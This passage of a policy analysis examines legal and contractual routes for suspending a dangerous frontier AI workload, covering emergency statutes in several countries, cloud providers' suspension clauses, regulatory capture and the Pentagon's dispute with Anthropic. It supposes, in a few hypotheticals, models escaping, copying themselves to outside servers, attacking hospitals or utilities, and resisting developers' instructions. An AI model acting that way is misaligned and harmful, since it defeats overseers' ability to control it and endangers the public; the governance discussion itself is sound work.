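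A data center's network links would probably fall within the definition, but its computing chips probably would not, because they calculate rather than transmit. An order under section 606 might therefore disconnect a data center while a training run continued inside it. A separate part of the section applies in lesser national emergencies, but it covers radio stations and certain other transmitting devices rather than cables. If a model escaped in peacetime with no foreign state involved, the president would have to proclaim a nonexistent threat of war to use the power over cables.

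The newest of these powers applies directly to data centers. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires companies to have a license for advanced AI chips used in certain data centers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these data centers provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

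The rule has a stronger legal basis than the June letter because it applies to chips, which are plainly goods that export law covers. It gives officials influence over which customers a provider may serve. But it depends on where the customer is based, not on what the workload is doing, so it does not cover a dangerous training run by an American company. A license requirement is also not designed to stop a job that is already running, although the threat of losing access to chips might persuade a provider to cooperate.

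### Ministers' powers in Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia has gone further than the United States, with a law that ministers can use on the company that owns the machines. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers data storage and processing, among other sectors. Part 3A, added in 2021, lets the Minister for Home Affairs authorize a direction requiring a company to take, or refrain from, a specified action in response to a serious incident.

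The minister must be satisfied that the incident is affecting or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset, and that there is a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's stability, defense or national security. The minister must also be satisfied that no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response, that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and that the direction is proportionate and technically feasible. The minister must first consult the company unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the direction. An authorization lasts up to 20 days.

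A data center counts as a critical asset mainly when it primarily serves government bodies or handles important business data for operators of other critical infrastructure. A site that trains models for one AI developer might not qualify. The minister can apparently still direct its operator if the model's activity is harming another critical asset, such as a power grid, because the minister can also direct other companies in the listed sectors.

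The Australian law protects a company from being sued for obeying a direction in good faith. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not give compute providers this protection. If a direction would not be enough, the Australian minister can ask the country's signals intelligence agency to act on the computers directly, but only for a cyberattack and only if the prime minister and the defense minister agree.

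The main gap is that the power depends on harm to infrastructure. It would not cover a model that was helping someone make a pathogen without disturbing any computer system. Judicial review is also narrower than usual. Companies cannot use the ordinary statute for challenging government decisions, although they can still ask the courts to rule on whether the minister acted lawfully.

In September 2024 the British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure. The designation brought closer government support but did not empower ministers to give orders. To order a suspension, a minister would have to use one of three older laws, none of which Parliament wrote with AI in mind.

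| Law | Who decides | Danger required | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long | Serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, present or about to occur | Anyone |
| Communications Act 2003, section 132 | The Secretary of State, through the regulator Ofcom | A threat to public safety, public health or national security | Communications networks and services, and facilities associated with them |
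| Investigatory Powers Act 2016, section 252 | The Secretary of State, with a judicial commissioner's approval | A need to act for national security | Telecommunications operators, broadly defined |

The Civil Contingencies Act is the only one of the three that clearly covers a compute provider. Ministers could make an emergency regulation ordering a data center to stop a workload. The regulation could last up to 30 days, but it would lapse within about a week unless Parliament approved it. Ministers must show that existing law is inadequate. No government has used this part of the act, and officials would be drafting the first regulation during a crisis.

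Section 132 allows ministers to have a service suspended, but it was written for telephone and internet companies. A data center that rents out chips would have a good argument that it is not one. A notice under the 2016 act might apply to a cloud company, because the definition of an operator includes many services that store or manage communications. Such a notice can require conduct to deal with an emergency, and the recipient may not disclose the notice's existence. Whether "conduct" includes switching off a customer's training run is untested.

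The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would give British ministers a clearer power. The Secretary of State could direct operators of large data centers when a threat to their systems endangers national security. The bill also covers the biggest data centers that companies run for their own use, so the power would be useful against a developer that owns its machines. But the bill protects data centers' systems from attack, and it is less clear that a minister could use it when those systems are working properly and the danger is the customer's model.

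### Classified knowledge and secrecy

The best reason to give national-security officials this power is that they may have information nobody else has. An intelligence agency that intercepts a foreign group's messages could learn that the group had stolen a model's weights, and whose machines it was running them on, before the developer noticed the theft. This advantage is largest for theft and foreign misuse. It is small when an operator loses control of a model, because the evidence is then mainly in the developer's logs.

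These officials are also available around the clock. CISA takes reports of cyberattacks at any hour, and intelligence agencies and the White House keep permanent watch centers. A new regulator would need years to build the same coverage. However, a watch officer who can receive a warning at 3 a.m. may not be able to assess it, and Kessler's evidence in July suggests that even the export bureau relied on CAISI for such assessments.

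The June directive was fast more because officials had no procedure to follow than because they were prepared. They did not have to hold a hearing, consult other departments or give the company reasons. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could be about as fast, even though it requires written grounds. Writing a page of reasons would not have delayed the June 12 letter by much, and if the reasons were weak, it might have made that clear to Lutnick.

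Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks and found that they could do what Fable had done, which was its most useful finding. If officials had shared Amazon's report with Anthropic and asked for such a test before sending the letter, they would have had a stronger basis for their decision, whatever the result. The public learned the letter's wording only because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

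Officials with broad discretion can also influence companies without issuing an order. An official told Axios that no other model on the market passed the bar set by Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. There was no published test for that level. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the government finished a framework for reviewing frontier models in early August but did not release it. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. On June 26, another developer limited its release to a small group of partners at the government's request. When a company agrees to a request, there is no order for it to appeal or for a court to review.

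Some of the secrecy is avoidable. Frontier developers and large cloud companies employ people with security clearances, who could examine classified evidence and point out an error before an order took effect. A compute provider's engineers can carry out an order without seeing that evidence, because they only need to know which account to cut off, by what time and for how long. But without the evidence they can't tell whether the order is sound, and have to trust the official who signed it.

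## The provider acting on its own judgment

A compute provider can stop a customer's workload without an order. Its contract usually gives it a right to suspend service, and its staff control the machines. Amazon used this right in January 2021 to take the social network Parler offline, and Microsoft used it in September 2025 against a unit of the Israeli military. Neither customer was running a frontier AI workload, but both cases show large providers using their discretion when they suspect a customer of causing harm.

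A provider can choose not to suspend a workload even when its contract allows it to, and the government cannot compel a suspension without a separate legal power. The contractual right also applies only to the provider's own customers, so it does not exist where a developer owns its data centers.

### Suspension clauses at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the broadest clause of the three. Its customer agreement, last updated on June 1, 2026, lets AWS suspend all or part of its services "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that one of several conditions exists. These include use that poses a security risk to AWS or any third party, use that exposes either to liability, and a material breach of the agreement. The clause would clearly cover a model attacking a hospital's computers from AWS machines, even if AWS could not yet show that the developer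 had broken a rule.

Under Google's cloud terms, Google asks a customer who violates the acceptable use policy to correct the violation, and may suspend service if the customer has not done so within 24 hours. But the customer does not seem to be guaranteed that time. Google may suspend service immediately if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its own services or other customers, or to comply with the law. It may also do so if the customer breaches any of a list of restrictions, which includes a ban on violating the acceptable use policy. A revision in September 2026 let Google end a contract at once for a breach that the customer cannot cure, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

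Microsoft has promised its customers the most restraint. Its online subscription agreement, which dates from 2019 and is still on its website, lets it suspend only the minimum necessary part of the service, and only while the problem lasts. Microsoft must give notice first unless it reasonably believes it has to act immediately.

Microsoft's product terms prohibit customers from breaking into or disrupting any device or network, and from using a service in a way that a "governmental order or decree" forbids. If the Secretary of Commerce ordered a developer to suspend a model and the developer refused, Microsoft could cut off the developer under the second prohibition, even if the order did not bind Microsoft.

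| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds relevant to a dangerous model | Security risk to anyone, possible liability, material breach | Policy violation, danger to Google's services or other customers | Violation of the use policy or other terms |
| Notice | At the time of suspension | 24 hours to correct a violation, or none on the immediate grounds | In advance, unless Microsoft must act immediately |
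| Who decides | AWS, by reasonable determination | Google, on reasonable belief for some immediate grounds | Microsoft, if a violation has occurred |
| Extent | Any part or all of the services | Any part or all of the services | Minimum necessary part |

In each case the provider can decide without outside approval. The differences in wording matter most when the provider is wrong. AWS needs only a reasonable determination, so a suspension based on an honest mistake and good evidence may still comply with the contract. Microsoft's right to suspend depends on the customer actually having broken the terms. On a literal reading, a mistaken suspension could put Microsoft in breach, however strong the evidence seemed.

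None of these clauses mentions loss of control of an AI model. A provider would have to treat the incident as a security risk or a breach of contract, which is easy if the model is attacking other companies. It is harder if a model in training has started to resist its developer's instructions but has not affected anyone else.

AWS may also end a contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". An official with no power to order AWS to drop a customer could therefore ask it to, and AWS would have a contractual right to comply. This clause covers termination, which is more drastic than a temporary suspension.

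These are standard terms, and a frontier developer that spends billions of dollars on computing power normally negotiates its own. Google's terms do not apply to customers who signed a separate offline agreement. The large developers' contracts are mostly confidential, and some may require longer notice or give the developer time to fix a problem. A government that counts on providers to act voluntarily should find out whether those contracts allow it.

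### Amazon and Parler

Parler, a social network with few rules about what users could post, ran on AWS. In its *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021), AWS told a federal court that it had received reports of threatening content on Parler in mid-November 2020. Amazon said it began sending Parler examples on November 17 and continued for seven weeks, according to NBC Philadelphia.

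On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Three days later, AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 p.m. on January 10, because the platform posed "a very real risk to public safety". AWS cut off service that night, 54 days after its first report to Parler. Amazon later called the suspension a "last resort", as PBS reported in *Amazon doesn't have to restore Parler web service, judge says* (2021).

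Parler disputed that it had received a real warning; by its account, it had about two days' notice. Its chief executive, John Matze, swore in *Declaration of John Matze Jr. In Support* (2021) that AWS had given no sign before January 8 that it considered Parler's moderation a violation. Parler (2021) added in a court filing that AWS had flagged no specific content between December 19 and January 8. In mid-December, according to the same filing, AWS had pledged that it was "definitely in this journey with" Parler.

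AWS had good evidence, because anyone with an account could read the posts on Parler. Parler admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. With a frontier model, AWS would instead need to look inside a private workload or estimate what the system might do next.

Parler sued on the morning of January 11 and asked for an ex parte order restoring its service. Its lawyers had not certified any effort to notify AWS, so Judge Barbara Rothstein required them to notify the company and held a hearing on January 14. She ruled against Parler a week later, ten days after it went offline.

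Parler had relied on a clause that gave it 30 days to fix a breach. In its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington pointed out that the next clause let AWS suspend or terminate immediately. The judge also found that forcing AWS to host violent content would not serve the public interest, and Parler conceded that money could compensate for much of its harm. The judge did not dismiss Parler's underlying claims.

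A developer could not expect a court to restore its service within hours, but it might do better than Parler did. Parler had not denied that some of its users' posts violated AWS's policy, whereas a developer would probably deny any violation. The 2021 contract, as the court described it, also only required AWS to determine that Parler was in breach. AWS's determination must now be reasonable and the breach must be material, which gives a judge more to examine.

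Parler returned on another host in mid-February, about five weeks after the suspension. A frontier developer would find it harder to move a large training run.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft had reason to look into the Israeli military's use of its cloud months before it reduced the military's access. The Associated Press and The Guardian had both reported on that use earlier in 2025, according to AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). Microsoft commissioned a review, which "found no evidence to date" that the military had broken its terms of service.

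The Guardian reported on August 6 that a military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls, allegedly collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. On August 15, Microsoft (2025) opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. On September 25, 50 days after the article, it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's services.

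Microsoft did not look at the recordings because, as its president, Brad Smith, explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company does not read customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements and staff emails, and found that Israel's defense ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and some AI services, which supported part of the Guardian's report. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

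The company's employees may also have given it unreliable information. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* reproduces the Guardian's report that senior executives feared some Israel-based staff had concealed information during the first review. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that some employees managing projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists. People familiar with the internal inquiry said it had examined their "conflicting loyalties". A provider's judgment can therefore be mistaken even when no money is at stake, because headquarters depends on the staff closest to the customer.

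Microsoft discussed its decision with the ministry, and there is no sign that the ministry challenged it in court. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* carries the Guardian's report that the unit appeared to move the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use AWS instead. If the unit did move the data then, it had emptied the storage weeks before Microsoft suspended it, and the ministry had little need to go to court.

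Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions and left its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, in place. A provider could suspend a frontier workload as selectively if the developer kept it in a separate account, although Microsoft had seven weeks to work out which subscriptions to disable.

Microsoft closed the investigation in June 2026 and promised stricter reviews before it signs contracts with security agencies, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones*. Nobody had examined the contents of the data by then either.

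### When a provider is well placed to act

The main arguments for leaving the decision to the provider are practical. The provider controls the machines, has staff on duty all night, and needs no sworn evidence or minister's signature. It can also act today, while the bills that would give officials emergency powers are still in Congress.

The argument for letting a provider act on its own judgment is strongest when the danger is visible from outside the workload. Suppose a bank's security team sees an attack from internet addresses that belong to AWS. The team calls AWS, which matches the addresses to an account, sees the same traffic on its own network and suspends the account within the hour. AWS would not need to know which model, if any, the account was running.

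The argument is also strong for stolen weights. A thief who rents machines under a false name is committing fraud, which is a ground for immediate suspension under AWS's agreement. The thief is also unlikely to sue. The provider would lose little revenue and would help the developer, which wants the copy gone. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act probably would not bind the provider in this situation, so voluntary suspension could fill that gap.

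The provider's position is much weaker if the customer is a well-known developer and the evidence is inside the workload. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to run the service or comply with the law. Google reserves the right to review a customer's data when it investigates a possible policy violation, but its engineers would have to interpret a rival's code and logs. Without help from the developer or a whistleblower, a provider might see only a large cluster working normally.

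Amazon's conduct in June 2026 is a closer parallel to a frontier emergency than either earlier case. It alerted officials to the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards but kept offering the model until Anthropic asked it to stop. Amazon may have judged that the flaw did not justify a suspension, and the public evidence supports that view. It may also have preferred to leave a costly decision about an important partner to the government.

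### Revenue, lawsuits and ties to the customer

The provider's immediate loss from a suspension could be smaller than it seems. Under AWS's standard terms, a suspended customer still owes the fees AWS bills during the suspension. The greater risk is that the customer takes its next contract elsewhere. Given the size of Anthropic's compute deals, no provider would want to lose a share of them over a false alarm. Other developers might also avoid a provider that had suspended a customer by mistake.

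Standard contracts protect providers fairly well against lawsuits. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for the unavailability of its services, and limits most other claims to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Google Cloud and Microsoft have similar limits. A provider that wrongly suspends a small customer therefore risks little money. But if a developer paid $10 billion a year, the limit would be $10 billion, and the provider's lawyers would want to be sure that the exclusions applied before it suspended the account.

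The same contracts also reduce what the provider stands to lose by leaving a workload running. AWS's customers have to cover its losses if outsiders sue over how they used the service. If a developer's model caused $1 billion in damage and the victims sued AWS, the developer would have to pay AWS's share, as long as it could afford to. AWS might still suffer in other ways, particularly if its own systems were damaged or the public blamed it. But a provider has a financial reason to wait for more evidence when suspending a workload would bring a certain, immediate loss and the harm to others is uncertain.

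Ownership ties between cloud providers and AI companies add to this reluctance. In 2024 Heim and colleagues noted that many leading AI companies ran large clouds or had strategic partnerships with companies that did, and that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were investigating these ties. The ties have grown since. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services. The next month Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spending $30 billion on Azure. Amazon and Google have also invested billions in Anthropic while selling it computing power.

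If a compute provider has invested in a developer, suspending the developer's model reduces both the provider's sales and the value of its shares in the developer. The provider may also know the developer's managers well and accept their reassurances too readily. But it can also hear of problems sooner through those relationships. Amazon reported the flaw in a model its researchers were testing, even though Amazon had invested in the model's developer.

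A provider that competes with its customer also has a reason to suspend workloads too readily. An outage at Anthropic could bring new customers to rivals that host its models, such as Google and SpaceX. Such a provider might act on weak evidence, or hesitate over strong evidence for fear of being accused of sabotage.

Parler similarly claimed that Amazon had suspended it to help Twitter. The judge found no evidence of an agreement between the two companies, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. Anthropic could more plausibly accuse Google of a commercial motive, because Google competes with it directly. But the antitrust provision Parler used prohibits only agreements between separate parties, so it would not apply to a provider that acted alone. Anthropic would need another claim, such as breach of contract.

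Providers may also be slow to act. Amazon and Microsoft each took more than seven weeks from the warning to the suspension, even though neither customer was nearly as important to the provider's business as a frontier developer would be. Amazon acted only after a riot drew intense public attention, and Microsoft only after a newspaper investigation did. An attack that was obvious from network traffic would probably get a faster response. But if the evidence was disputed and the customer was a major developer, a provider would have stronger reasons to delay than Amazon or Microsoft had.

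### Giving the switch to a regulator

One proposed remedy is to let a regulator shut models down, because a company that would lose sales from a shutdown will be slow to order one. Letting companies sue the regulator for damages if it stopped a model needlessly would discourage careless use of this power.

The switch could be a legal power or a technical control. With a legal power, the regulator would order the provider to stop a workload, and the provider's staff would stop it. The data center would work as before, but the provider would have no discretion and could no longer treat its own commercial losses as a reason to wait.

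A technical control, perhaps built into the chips, would let the regulator stop a workload by turning off the machines itself, even if the provider refused. But the regulator would still need the provider's records to know which machines to turn off, since developers start and move copies of a model all the time. The control would also be an attractive target, because an attacker who took it over could shut down many data centers at once.

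The right to sue would require new legislation in the United States, because the Federal Tort Claims Act generally bars claims for damages over officials' policy judgments, including bad ones. Congress would also have to decide who paid the damages. A model that earns $50 billion a year brings in nearly $1 billion a week. If an agency as small as CAISI had to pay such a sum itself, it would be at least as hesitant as any provider. If the Treasury paid, the agency could act more freely, but the prospect of damages would discourage mistakes less.

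Congress could instead leave the decision to suspend with the provider and change who bears the cost. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for healthy birds it has to destroy during an outbreak of avian flu, but not for birds that have already died of the disease. Farmers therefore have a reason to report an outbreak early. The government could similarly compensate a provider that suspended a workload in good faith and immediately told the authorities why. Providers that compete with their customers would have to be excluded, because otherwise Google could collect public money for shutting down Claude, a rival to its own models.

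## Capture, political misuse and failure to act

Commercial interests can distort a provider's judgment, but giving the decision to government only replaces those pressures with others. A decision-maker is captured when it comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Political misuse means using an emergency power to punish, favor or coerce for reasons other than the danger. A decision-maker may also hesitate because it fears blame, even if nobody has tried to influence it.

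Capture, political misuse and failure to act are hard to prove because each can look like a sound decision. Suppose a Commerce Department official sees signs in logs that a developer's model tried to copy itself to an outside server, but sends no order to the developer or its compute provider. That decision is proper if the official checked and found that the copying was part of a test, but it is capture if he accepted the developer's explanation without checking it because he hopes to work for the developer next year.

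Suppose a model has broken into a hospital's computers. The Secretary of Commerce orders the compute provider to cut off the developer, whose chief executive criticized the president last week. The order is proper if the Secretary would have issued it against any developer whose model did this. But if a model from a rival friendly to the president did the same thing in the spring and the Secretary let it run, the order is probably punishment for the criticism.

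Fear of blame mostly leads officials to delay. An official might learn at 2 a.m. that a model seems to be attacking water utilities, then wait until noon for a second opinion before ordering the provider to suspend it. Waiting may be sensible if the evidence is ambiguous and the opinion could change her mind. But if she is already convinced and only wants someone else to sign off, she is leaving the utilities exposed for ten hours to protect herself.

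### Why an official might wait

Officials have reason to expect more blame for acting than for waiting. In 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, David Sencer, the head of the US Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The government stopped the program that December after reports linked the vaccine to a paralyzing illness, and Sencer lost his job early the next year.

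Someone deciding whether to suspend a frontier model would face a similar imbalance. An unjustified suspension harms identifiable people, starting with the developer's customers, while nobody sees the disaster that a justified one prevents. An official who does nothing gets blamed only if the disaster happens, and can then point out that others had the same warning.

### Evaluators paid by the developer

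Capture can happen without bribery when a decision-maker gets its facts from the industry and ends up serving it unintentionally. Most current proposals rely on outside evaluators for those facts. Stanciuc reports that under the draft bill Anthropic circulated, a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

That condition would stop a developer from buying a favorable report, but the developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Evaluators would know this, and a firm with only five possible customers can hardly afford to lose one.

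An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter how auditors are paid. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some of the plants, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

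Governments could copy much of this for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and CAISI could repeat a sample of the tests. Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder, because few firms can evaluate a frontier model and developers would want to vet anyone with close access to theirs. Whether a model might escape is also much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so repeating a test would settle fewer disputes.

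Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could presumably withdraw a lax evaluator's license, but developers would still pay the evaluators. If an evaluator played down a danger, Commerce might never consider an order to anyone, and the compute provider would probably not notice the omission.

### Bills drafted by the companies they would govern

Companies often draft bills for lawmakers, who have a legitimate reason to accept the help. A developer knows which workloads it can stop, how quickly, and what else would stop with them, and few congressional offices employ anyone who knows this. But a company can also write defenses for itself into the bill.

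One way to test for capture is to compare the company's draft with a bill somebody else wrote and ask who gains from each difference. This is a better test than authorship, which does not prove capture on its own. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them, and it is hard to see how the public gains from self-certification.

The purpose of requiring Commerce to go to court before suspending a model is less clear, because the requirement would protect Anthropic's revenue but also any developer against an official with a grudge. By the time the draft leaked, Anthropic had been through the June export controls and a longer dispute with the Pentagon that began in February.

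### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, mostly from undisputed evidence. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

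On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

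Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

That sentence was the closest the dispute came to a suspension order. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon and supply computing power to Anthropic. Read literally, the announcement required them to choose between the two customers. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost much of its computing power without anyone ordering a shutdown. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose this ban.

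Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California it claimed retaliation, which the First Amendment forbids. To succeed, it had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

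On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the measures while the case continued but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, she called the government's treatment of a company that had disagreed with it "Orwellian". On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and the Pentagon's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The day after the formal designation, the memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

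In the other case, by contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to pause the designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

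Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In August, the government's appeal against the California injunction was on hold pending the Washington court's ruling.

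### What the dispute shows about courts

The California case shows that a judge can stop a politically motivated measure within weeks and establish the motive. But the officials made this unusually easy by expressing their anger publicly. An official who kept quiet and cited only technical risks would leave a judge much less evidence of a political motive.

The Washington ruling is more worrying for anyone who relies on courts. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They also suggested that Claude's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its maker were reason enough to see a risk. Every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable, so if judges took the same approach to a suspension order, an official could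 justify suspending almost any developer's model by saying that the government did not trust the company.

The dispute is much weaker evidence about shutdown powers themselves. Both statutes concern what the government buys. Nobody ordered Anthropic or a compute provider to stop a workload, and nobody claimed that Claude was escaping or about to kill people. A judge might defer far more to an official who made such a claim. Lin wrote that a genuine emergency can justify acting first and hearing the company afterwards. The 17 days before her injunction would also have been far more damaging if Claude had been offline throughout.

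Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model on its own systems, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down that copy. An order to suspend it would therefore have to bind whoever runs the machines, not just Anthropic.

### The 2010 debate over an internet kill switch

Americans have argued about emergency shutdown powers before. In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency, initially for 30 days. A new center in the Department of Homeland Security could then have ordered the owners of critical systems, such as power grids and telephone networks, to take emergency measures. The bill required the least disruptive measures feasible and gave companies that obeyed some protection from lawsuits.

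Opponents called Lieberman's bill an internet kill switch. Lieberman weakened his case by telling CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that the United States needed the same ability. Civil liberties groups objected that the bill was unclear about which systems it covered and what the government could order, and that an order might silence lawful speech. A later version barred courts from reviewing which systems the government had listed. Then, in January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests, which gave opponents a vivid example of misuse.

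The sponsors replied that the president already had a blunter power under section 606 of the Communications Act, and that their bill would limit its use. They reintroduced the bill in February 2011 with a sentence barring any official from shutting down the internet, but Congress never passed it.

Similar objections now apply to AI shutdown bills. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control could cover trivial misbehavior, and under the FRONTIER Act a developer might wait six weeks for a judge. Anthropic insists that a court decide first, which is a version of the 2010 complaint about unchecked power. Sponsors can also reply, as they did then, that without a new law officials will stretch existing ones, as happened with export controls in June.

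The comparison is weaker on speech, because suspending one model leaves its users able to talk to each other and to use a rival model. An order to switch off a whole building would be closer to what people feared in 2010, because it would also take unrelated websites and services offline.

### Reasons, consultation and reports to Congress

In 2010, the sponsors hoped careful drafting would prevent abuse. The Pentagon dispute tested three such safeguards, because the statute in the California case required all three.

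Written reasons did not prevent the designation, but they helped to overturn it. Hegseth had to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He signed statements saying so, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no discussion of any alternative in the record. Michael wrote the memo justifying the designation after Hegseth had announced it. In mid-March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later, he cited only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with future versions. Lin treated the shift as a sign that the reasons were a pretext.

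A suspension law could make boilerplate harder to write by requiring officials to answer specific questions. For example, an official might have to explain why restricting one workload would not be enough, and why the order had to bind the compute provider as well as the developer. This requirement would do little about an official who ignores a warning, unless the law also required officials to put a refusal to act in writing.

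The Pentagon's consultation process also failed. Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence, but the department used Michael's memo instead, even though he was the official negotiating with Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act's consultation requirement is similarly weak because the only person the Secretary of Commerce must consult is an under secretary whom the Secretary appoints. The AI Kill Switch Act is somewhat better because it requires consultation with officials outside the department, though they all answer to the same president.

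Somebody at Anthropic would have been the most useful person to consult. Michael mainly feared that the company had a back door into Claude on military systems. Anthropic could have explained that it had none, and the government later stopped relying on the claim that it did.

Hegseth also had to explain the alternatives to Congress. He sent six identical letters to committees, but none included the explanation, and Congress does not seem to have asked for it. Reports to legislators are slow at best, and the president's party may hold the majority on the committees. Committees could do more about inaction, since they can ask months later why nobody answered a warning. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, committees would receive a copy of each provisional order, but an official who ignored a warning would have no order to send.

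### Protection from dismissal after Trump v. Slaughter

An official is freer to resist political pressure if the president cannot dismiss them for resisting. For 90 years, Congress could protect the members of many federal commissions by letting the president remove them only for specified causes, such as neglect of duty.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal without cause was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling expressly overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which such protections rested. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's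 power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve.

Ordering a private company to stop a workload looks like a clear use of executive power, so an AI safety commission whose members the president can't remove at will would probably fail in court if it could issue such orders itself. Congress could still give the decision to a judge, which strengthens the case for having courts issue the orders. The ruling concerns the president's power over federal officials, so a state such as California could still protect its own decision-maker from removal if the state constitution allowed it.

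A weaker rule would require the president to notify Congress before dismissing whoever decides on suspensions. The law already requires this for inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the required 30 days' notice.

Losing job protection matters more for whether officials hesitate to act than for whether they are captured. An official who could not be dismissed for a false alarm would have less reason to wait for a second signature before ordering a suspension. The loss matters less for capture because protection also makes a captured official harder to remove.

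### Naming one body as the only decider

A law can also prevent misuse by letting only one body order a suspension. Anthropic's draft does this by giving Commerce the sole right to petition the court. The clause targets improvised orders, in which an official who lacks a suitable power uses one meant for another field. Developers and compute providers would know whose order to obey, and a president could not try one department after another until one agreed.

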